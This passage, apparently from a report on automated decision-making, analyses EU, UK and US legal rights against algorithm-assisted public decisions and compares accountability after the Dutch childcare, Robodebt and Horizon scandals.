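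That suggestion leaves room for the trick described earlier, in which the agency tells Nadia about her rent but not her addresses. The rest of the judgment limits the trick by requiring an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the software used. She has a separate right to see those data and check that they are correct. An agency that concealed the fourth address would be in breach, and Nadia would recognise the mistake as soon as she saw the address. She would find it much harder to show that the software drew a bad inference from correct data.

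The Court ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's general rule excluding access wherever it would endanger a trade secret. The arrangement is sensible, but the person may still never see the material, and a judge who reads it without her may miss errors she would recognise, such as an address where she never lived.

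The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment explains a right that comes with automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a caseworker really made the decision, the person affected can still ask for her data, but she can't rely on the judgment to find out how her score was calculated.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. Under Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, a person can demand an explanation from whoever made a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

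*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes an explanation under the GDPR, which should reveal the logic of the system, from one under Article 86, which should reveal why the human chose to rely on the system's output. The second is more useful for addressing automation bias, because a caseworker who has to write down why she accepted a 64% score may notice that she has no reason beyond the score. But she may also write that she "considered all the evidence", and Article 86 does not entitle Nadia to a new decision if the explanation is poor.

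A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people. A tool that summarises interviews might be exempt on this ground, although its summaries can do as much damage as a score. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation, which may matter most in policing.

It is hard to say when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its *AI Act* (2025) page. But the delay covers three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article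 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. Read literally, the Act has given people this right since 2 August 2026, when most of its rules began to apply.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the other view, that the right will apply in practice only from December 2027. The best argument for this is that the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed chapter, so until then an agency can say that no system is legally high-risk. No court appears to have settled the point.

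Operators of systems already in use may have much longer to comply. The EU AI Act does not apply to them if the system entered service before the rules for high-risk systems apply, unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption refers to the whole Act, so it seems to cover the right to an explanation in Article 86 too. A benefits agency that installed its software in 2026 could therefore refuse someone's claim in 2029 and argue that it owed no explanation under the Act.

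### Britain's rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. The old article forbade significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new ones generally allow them with safeguards. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain forbidden unless the person gives explicit consent or there is a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

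The safeguards in Article 22C require an organisation to give people information about the automated decisions it takes about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions. These resemble the EU's minimum rights. The article sets no deadline for a reply. Like its EU counterpart, it does not require the organisation to change the decision if the person is right.

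All of this depends on the test of meaningful human involvement in Article 22A. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Nadia's 64% is clearly profiling. The more a caseworker relied on it, the stronger her argument that no human was meaningfully involved.

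In its Child Benefit exercise, HMRC suspended payments as it opened its enquiries. If it repeated the exercise and staff suspended payments for every name on the list without looking at anything else, a claimant could argue that the suspension itself was an automated decision, even if an official signed the letter. HMRC could reply that the suspension was temporary, or that officials had meaningfully decided how to treat the whole group. The second reply seems weak, because the legal test concerns the decision about the individual.

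Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. They could use this power to rule out two-minute reviews, or to declare a light check sufficient and so remove the safeguards from everyone whose case gets one.

### The duty to inquire and the duty to decide

British public bodies must also follow principles that judges developed long before algorithms became a concern. Courts apply these principles in judicial review, when they decide whether a public body acted lawfully. They hold whether or not a machine took the decision, so they also cover decisions that people make with an algorithm's help.

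The duty to inquire is usually traced to a dispute in Tameside. In 1976 a minister ordered the newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The House of Lords sided with the council. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. A caseworker who stops a payment because of a travel match, without checking the payroll file available to her, may fail that test.

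However, the duty is not very demanding. Officials can mostly decide how much to investigate, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. Courts may expect more when someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

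Public bodies may also have to investigate the software they use. According to *AI in local decision making*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain the source or quality of its key data. The Court of Appeal reached a related result under equality law in 2020. South Wales Police had used live face recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer would not reveal its training data. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for secrecy but held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty.

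The other principle is that an official with discretion must actually use it. In a 1970 case, the housing minister had refused to let a company called Lavender dig for minerals on good farmland, because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, since he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An official who always refuses when software rates a case "high risk" has arguably let the software decide in the same way.

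In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) apply principles of procedural fairness to automation bias. An official who defers to a program built by her own department may be "fettering" her discretion, which means restricting her own freedom to decide. If an outside company wrote the program, she may have improperly delegated the decision to its developers. They think uncritical reliance "probably" breaches these principles. They surveyed France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that fairness problems caused by automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of them.

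The practical advice from Zerilli and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this argument. Where a machine clearly performs better at part of a task, they would effectively bar humans from interfering with its output. This may well reduce errors. But if Parliament gave that part of the decision to an official, an agency that forbids her to depart from the software has deliberately fettered her discretion. The agency would need legislation that lets the machine decide, and then the rules on automated decisions would apply.

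### How a court might find automation bias unlawful

When Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) examined these principles in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, no British court had applied them to automation bias. Besides discussing the two duties, Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who looks only at the software's prompt may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. An official who uses an output for a purpose it was not designed for may have taken account of an irrelevant consideration or made an error of fact.

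Only some claimants have to prove automation bias. For example, suppose the summary of a trade unionist's asylum interview left out the words "while I lived at home", and the refusal letter says that she denied ever being arrested. She can use the transcript to show that she did not, and the court need not ask why the official got it wrong. She would also normally have a better route than judicial review, because most people refused asylum in Britain can appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the facts again.

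Cases are hard when nothing is visibly missing from the decision. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a triage system in which everyone the software flags as high risk receives an adverse decision. The officials may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the flags may be right. A court would need detailed data about the decisions to tell which, and the government may not have collected or published that data.

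With the right data, a court could use the method that Stevenson and Doleac applied to Virginia's sentencing scores. Applicants at 59% and 61% are almost the same, so if Nadia's agency left the decision to its caseworkers, and they refused 15% of the first group and 90% of the second, the label would explain most of the difference. This would be strong evidence that the caseworkers were following the label. The agency would then have a lot to explain, even though the gap would not prove that any one caseworker had ignored the file.

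A claimant has to start the case promptly, and within three months at most. Even if she wins, she may gain little, because the court usually sends the decision back to the same agency, which can refuse her again after considering her case properly. The court will normally grant no remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error.

### Due process in three American cases

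The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. People there who challenge a public body's software rely mostly on the Constitution, which bars the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide what safeguards due process requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much further safeguards would help, and the burden they would place on the government. This protection applies even when an official signed the decision.

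In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence even though the defendant could not fully examine how his risk scores were calculated. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges and received six years. The report that the judge read before sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis saw the scores and could check the answers and public records used to produce them, but the company would not reveal how it weighted this information. The court required written warnings to accompany such scores and said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

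Of Nadia's four targets, Loomis could dispute the input but not the inference. The court thought this acceptable largely because the judge was free to disagree with the score. Green criticises this reasoning.

Houston's teachers did better. Their school district used a company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but not the equations or computer code, which the district did not have either. The district told teachers it could not correct one person's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

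In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not order the company to reveal its secrets. If a public body adopts a secret method that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores while they remained unverifiable. The case is good evidence of how a judge may reason about secret scores, but it produced no final ruling that they are unlawful.

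*K.W. v. Armstrong* went furthest in protecting the right to contest. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many learned that their budgets were falling but not why. The state at first called the formula a trade secret, but the plaintiffs obtained it during the lawsuit. The courts stopped the cuts until the state sent notices that gave reasons, and a federal appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

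Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, they found much more to challenge than the notices. The state had built the tool from flawed records after discarding about two thirds of them. In 2016 the trial judge held that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated due process. He ordered the state to fix it, test it regularly and improve its notices and appeals. Of the three, this is the clearest example of an individual complaint leading a court to correct a whole system, and it depended on access that Loomis never had.

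Due process protects people against losing something they are already entitled to, so someone whose benefit the state cuts has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant like Nadia. Merely being investigated because of a fraud flag will often not count as a loss. Most claimants also need a lawyer to bring a due process case.

### What a signature changes

The table compares the main rights.

| Rule | Does it reach decision support? | What the person can obtain | Main weakness |
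|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the human review is a token one, or the decision-maker draws strongly on a score | Human intervention, a chance to respond and contest, and an explanation of the logic | A law can authorise automated decisions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision, and disputed starting dates |
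| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Only if there is no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Ministers can redefine meaningful involvement |
| UK judicial review | Yes | Usually a fresh decision by the same agency | Deference is hard to prove |
| US due process | Yes | Reasons and a hearing, and sometimes changes to the system | Covers only certain losses, and results vary |

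A human signature can remove the rights designed for automated decisions. Suppose a caseworker at Nadia's agency signs 200 refusals in a seven-hour day, or about one every two minutes. If the caseworker only copies the score into a letter, the refusal is legally automated in both the EU and Britain, but it may not be if she uses the two minutes to open a bank statement. Only the agency knows which she did, and it has a strong incentive to say that she checked the statement.

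*SCHUFA* closes part of this gap by placing the decision at the moment the software produces the score, so what the caseworker did afterwards matters less if she drew strongly on it. But as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses, the ruling rests on the German court's finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. Another court could find that officials in a different office rely on their software less. The judges set no percentage as a threshold. Officials who follow a score 97% of the time probably draw strongly on it, but Allegheny County's hotline workers, who overrode theirs far more often, would be a much harder case.

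Officials can agree with a score without relying on it, so the rate of agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance. A court that looked only at that rate might treat an office's decisions as automated even though its staff assessed each case carefully. It might also clear an office whose staff occasionally override the software just for appearances.

It is also unclear how far *SCHUFA* extends beyond credit agencies. The Court was worried that when one company passed a score to another, the person might be unable to get an explanation from either. Nadia's agency calculates its own score and could explain it. But if a signature took the refusal outside Article 22, the agency would have no duty under that article to give her the explanation. The Court's concern about circumvention seems to apply equally to that situation. British courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow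 it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

*SCHUFA* would probably not help an asylum applicant whose interview a language model has summarised. A summary gives no probability and recommends no result, so it would be hard to call it a decision, even if the official relied on it heavily. The updated text of Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, is broader. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, it would let people learn the reasoning behind any data processing whose results are applied to them, even if a human also took part.

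## Who answers for errors and who gains power

A court can order an agency to decide Nadia's claim again without establishing who caused the mistake. Who caused it is a question of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report.

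Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because an agency that publishes its model's code makes scrutiny easier but has not yet had to answer to anyone.

### Four parties to one mistake

Suppose Nadia's agency bought its software from a vendor and refused her because the software matched records by name alone. Four parties contributed to the refusal, and each can explain only part of it.

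| | What they control | What they can explain | Whom they usually answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The matching method and the model | How the score arose | The agency, under a contract |
| Agency leadership | The purchase, the purpose and the threshold | Why the agency uses the software | Ministers, auditors and courts |
| Manager | Caseloads and rules on overrides | Why a review takes two minutes | Agency leadership |
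| Caseworker | The individual decision | What she read before signing | Her manager |

Nadia will probably deal only with the caseworker, who knows least about the score. The vendor can truthfully say that the agency approved the method, the agency that it relied on the vendor's tests, the manager that there were too few staff, and the caseworker that she followed instructions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

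One remedy is to make the agency answer to Nadia for the whole mistake and let it recover the cost from the vendor. She would then have one opponent instead of four. But if taxpayers fund the damages and nobody inside the agency has to explain the mistake, its managers have little reason to act differently.

### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, moral and legal blame may also fall on the person closest to the failure, even if they had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the system.

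One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error, although it began with filter problems that managers had long ignored.

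Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that blame only them. The argument is based on a few famous accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

The argument would fit a caseworker who could not have found an error in the two minutes allowed. It fits the detective in Fargo less well, because the detective could have called Angela Lipps before her arrest. At the Post Office, the nearest humans were the sub-postmasters, who could not see how Horizon processed their transactions. Robodebt's claimants were even further from the software. In both cases, the organisation accused people outside its own staff, who had even less control than its staff did.

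### What followed three failures

The Dutch childcare scandal, Robodebt and Horizon all led to major public inquiries, which makes it possible to compare who answered for them.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee reported that the recovery of childcare allowances had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax service, but also parliament, which had passed a harsh law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the recoveries. The government resigned in January 2021, but this was a limited sanction because an election was due two months later anyway. The prime minister's party came first in that election and he kept his job. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges over the tax service's conduct, and the data protection fine only moved money between parts of the state.

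Australia's royal commission was more willing to name individuals. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it would not. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Scott Morrison, who proposed the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

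In the first volume of the Horizon inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the chair, Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Paula Vennells, its chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost an honour in 2024. The lawyer who led the Post Office's case against the sub-postmasters, and who did not appear at the inquiry, was later referred to a disciplinary council (Computer Weekly, *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, 2026). The police have been investigating since 2020.

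| | Dutch childcare allowance | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until defeat in court | About 5 years from the first mass stoppages in 2014 | About 4 years, 2015 to 2019 | About 20 years, 1999 to 2019 |
| Main consequence for those in charge | The government resigned | Findings against named ministers and officials | Loss of an honour, a disciplinary referral and a police investigation |
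| Compensation | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, over 40,000 of them by 2025 | About A$750 million in refunds, A$112 million from a 2020 settlement and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 | Over £1.2 billion by autumn 2025 |
| Who forced the correction | A parents' lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament | Claimants and legal aid lawyers | Sub-postmasters, journalists and a television drama |

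The flat Dutch payments alone come to at least €1.2 billion. Australia's A$112 million would have been only about A$260 each if split equally among everyone with an unlawful debt. The 555 sub-postmasters who sued settled for £57.75 million, which left them roughly £21,000 each after legal fees and funding costs. The government later offered them more.

Redress has also been difficult. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the claims process slow and adversarial and blames this largely on the Post Office's approach. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. According to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, a committee of MPs was still urging the company in 2026 to make an interim payment.

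Warnings from inside or near these systems had little effect. In 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax service advised it to compensate parents, but her superiors disregarded the advice. In Australia, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled several times that year that averaging could not establish a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other claimants could not rely on them. In Britain, Parliament did not quash the remaining convictions in bulk until May 2024, after a television drama that January prompted it to act.

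The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations. MPs can use it to ask whether the promised reforms have happened, but under Bovens's definition it creates accountability only if a minister who fails to carry out a recommendation may face consequences.

### From deciding cases to designing systems

The inquiries mostly looked for ministers and managers who had acted wrongly, but people who never see a case can also have great power over it. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace how such people gained this power in two Dutch agencies.

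Officials once assessed each applicant for a student grant personally. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a 1986 law, clerks only typed in the forms. Speeding fines changed similarly. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, the fine depended only on the recorded speed.

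Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the designers, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant before the software could apply them. For example, the student grant system contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading of such a rule can affect every student with travel expenses, not only those whose files a particular clerk handles.

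*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that the designers' influence has since grown. Software made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and about 90% of decisions on income tax returns. Other agencies used the resulting income figures for their own decisions. In the systems studied, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the program, so the ministers and senior managers who still formally approve changes can hardly judge those rules. When an agency withdrew a decision, staff sometimes could not delete it and could only add a note that it was wrong.

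American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and let people comment before adopting it. Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers can change a rule without this process when they translate it into code. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put over 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied public health insurance to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in 2005, but the state took about two years to fix it. Another incorrect rule favoured applicants by giving food stamps to students who did not qualify.

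Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, attribute such rules more often to mistakes or inattention than to programmers' intent.

Citron suspects that automation bias made caseworkers accept the software's wrong answers. Some probably did, but other caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors. They had noticed the problem but lacked the authority to correct it, so training them to be more sceptical would not have helped.

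### The power to choose a setting

In the earlier example with 100,000 benefit claimants, the higher threshold flagged 7,840 fewer honest people but missed 600 more frauds. Whoever set the threshold made that trade-off for every claimant. A caseworker who thought the threshold was too harsh could clear only the people in her own files.

The choice of data source can matter as much. The flight records HMRC used made some families appear to be abroad when payroll records would have shown them at work, and Robodebt's designers used yearly income to estimate what people earned each fortnight.

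A default determines what happens if nobody acts. Suppose 3,000 claimants do not reply when an agency asks them to confirm their details, and 600 of them are ineligible. Software that stops payments by default would cut off 2,400 eligible people, while software that continues them would keep paying the 600 who are ineligible. Defaults can also help people who would otherwise miss out. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the benefits agency prepares the child benefit application, which parents usually only have to check.

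Citron argues that agencies should open their code to the public, test it, and follow the usual rulemaking procedures for any new policy it contains. An agency could consult the public on coding choices that change who receives money or comes under suspicion, though doing so for every line of code would be absurd.

### The case for written rules

Officials with wide discretion can decide similar cases very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and 88% with another. The court assigned cases more or less at random. If both judges heard the same mix of cases, at least 83 of every 100 applicants would have received a different decision from the other judge.

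The Dutch officials who used to decide grants were also unfair. They gave women less because women could supposedly sew their own clothes, and a head of department once refused a student he had seen arrive by car. Software cannot penalise anyone for facts it is never given. But the Dutch tax service's risk system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, so Zouridis and colleagues go too far when they write that officials' prejudices no longer play a role in allocating benefits.

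A written rule is also easier to check than a hunch. Citron could count Colorado's wrong rules because the state had recorded each correction, but nobody could count its caseworkers' mistaken impressions in the same way. Researchers can find patterns in human decisions too, as Kleinberg did with a bail simulation, but they need thousands of cases, whereas an unlawful income limit can be found in a single line of code.

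This advantage depends on several conditions. Auditors have to see the version of the rule that the agency actually used, which is impossible if the agency's own engineers cannot isolate it. The system must also record which facts and rules led to each result, and Citron reports that those in Colorado and Texas did not. The code of a model that learned its weights may reveal little, so auditors need to run test cases. Test cases can also work well for ordinary rules. In 2007, auditors ran six food stamp cases through the Texas system and found that it got four wrong. Someone must also have the power to make the agency correct what the auditors find.

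Vendor secrecy can prevent people from finding and challenging a program's errors. Companies have a fair interest in stopping rivals from copying their work, but a court can protect that interest without keeping the code from everyone. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of a DNA analysis program to let a murder defendant's experts examine its source code under a confidentiality order. Secrecy can also hide faults in software that an agency wrote itself. In 2016 a judge gave a defence expert access to New York City's DNA software, and the expert found that it discarded some data in a way the city had not disclosed.

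Agencies are in the best position to demand access to a tool before they sign the contract. They could require the vendor to supply records, allow independent tests and let courts inspect the model. Some vendors may charge more or refuse to bid, but that is acceptable for a tool that influences who goes to prison or loses a benefit. These terms would not have prevented all three failures, because the Dutch and Australian governments controlled their own systems and still did not correct them for years.

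### Courts as users and regulators

Courts both use these tools and decide whether other public bodies may use them. Gentile (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* that opaque software could make a court's own rulings harder to challenge, so a court that uses it to save time may lose public confidence. This objection does not apply to tools like the Public Safety Assessment, because a defendant can add up the points.

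In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin trial judge had seen the COMPAS scores, and the state's highest court then decided whether judges could go on using them, so the state's courts were ruling on their own practice. Gentile criticises the ruling for understating how much a score can influence a sentence and prefers the approach of some European courts.

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council allowed public bodies to make some decisions entirely by algorithm, on several conditions. The body must disclose that it used an algorithm, and the person affected must be able to go to court. The body must also understand the program, including any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it processed that person's data. A year later, Italy's Council of State ruled against an algorithm that had sent some high-scoring teachers to schools far from home while lower-scoring ones got schools nearby. The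 court required such algorithms to be understandable and open to full review by judges.

Software made the decisions in both cases, unlike in *Loomis*, so the rulings may protect people less when an official signs off on the decision. Gentile also accepts that legislation can protect people more broadly than judgments, which settle particular disputes.

Flórez Rojas (2025) argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* that trust in courts erodes when their systems are opaque or reproduce biases in the data. This is plausible, but it rests on legal analysis and case studies, which cannot show how much trust falls. Courts can also fail people without using software. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, changed its interpretation of the law. It later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner.
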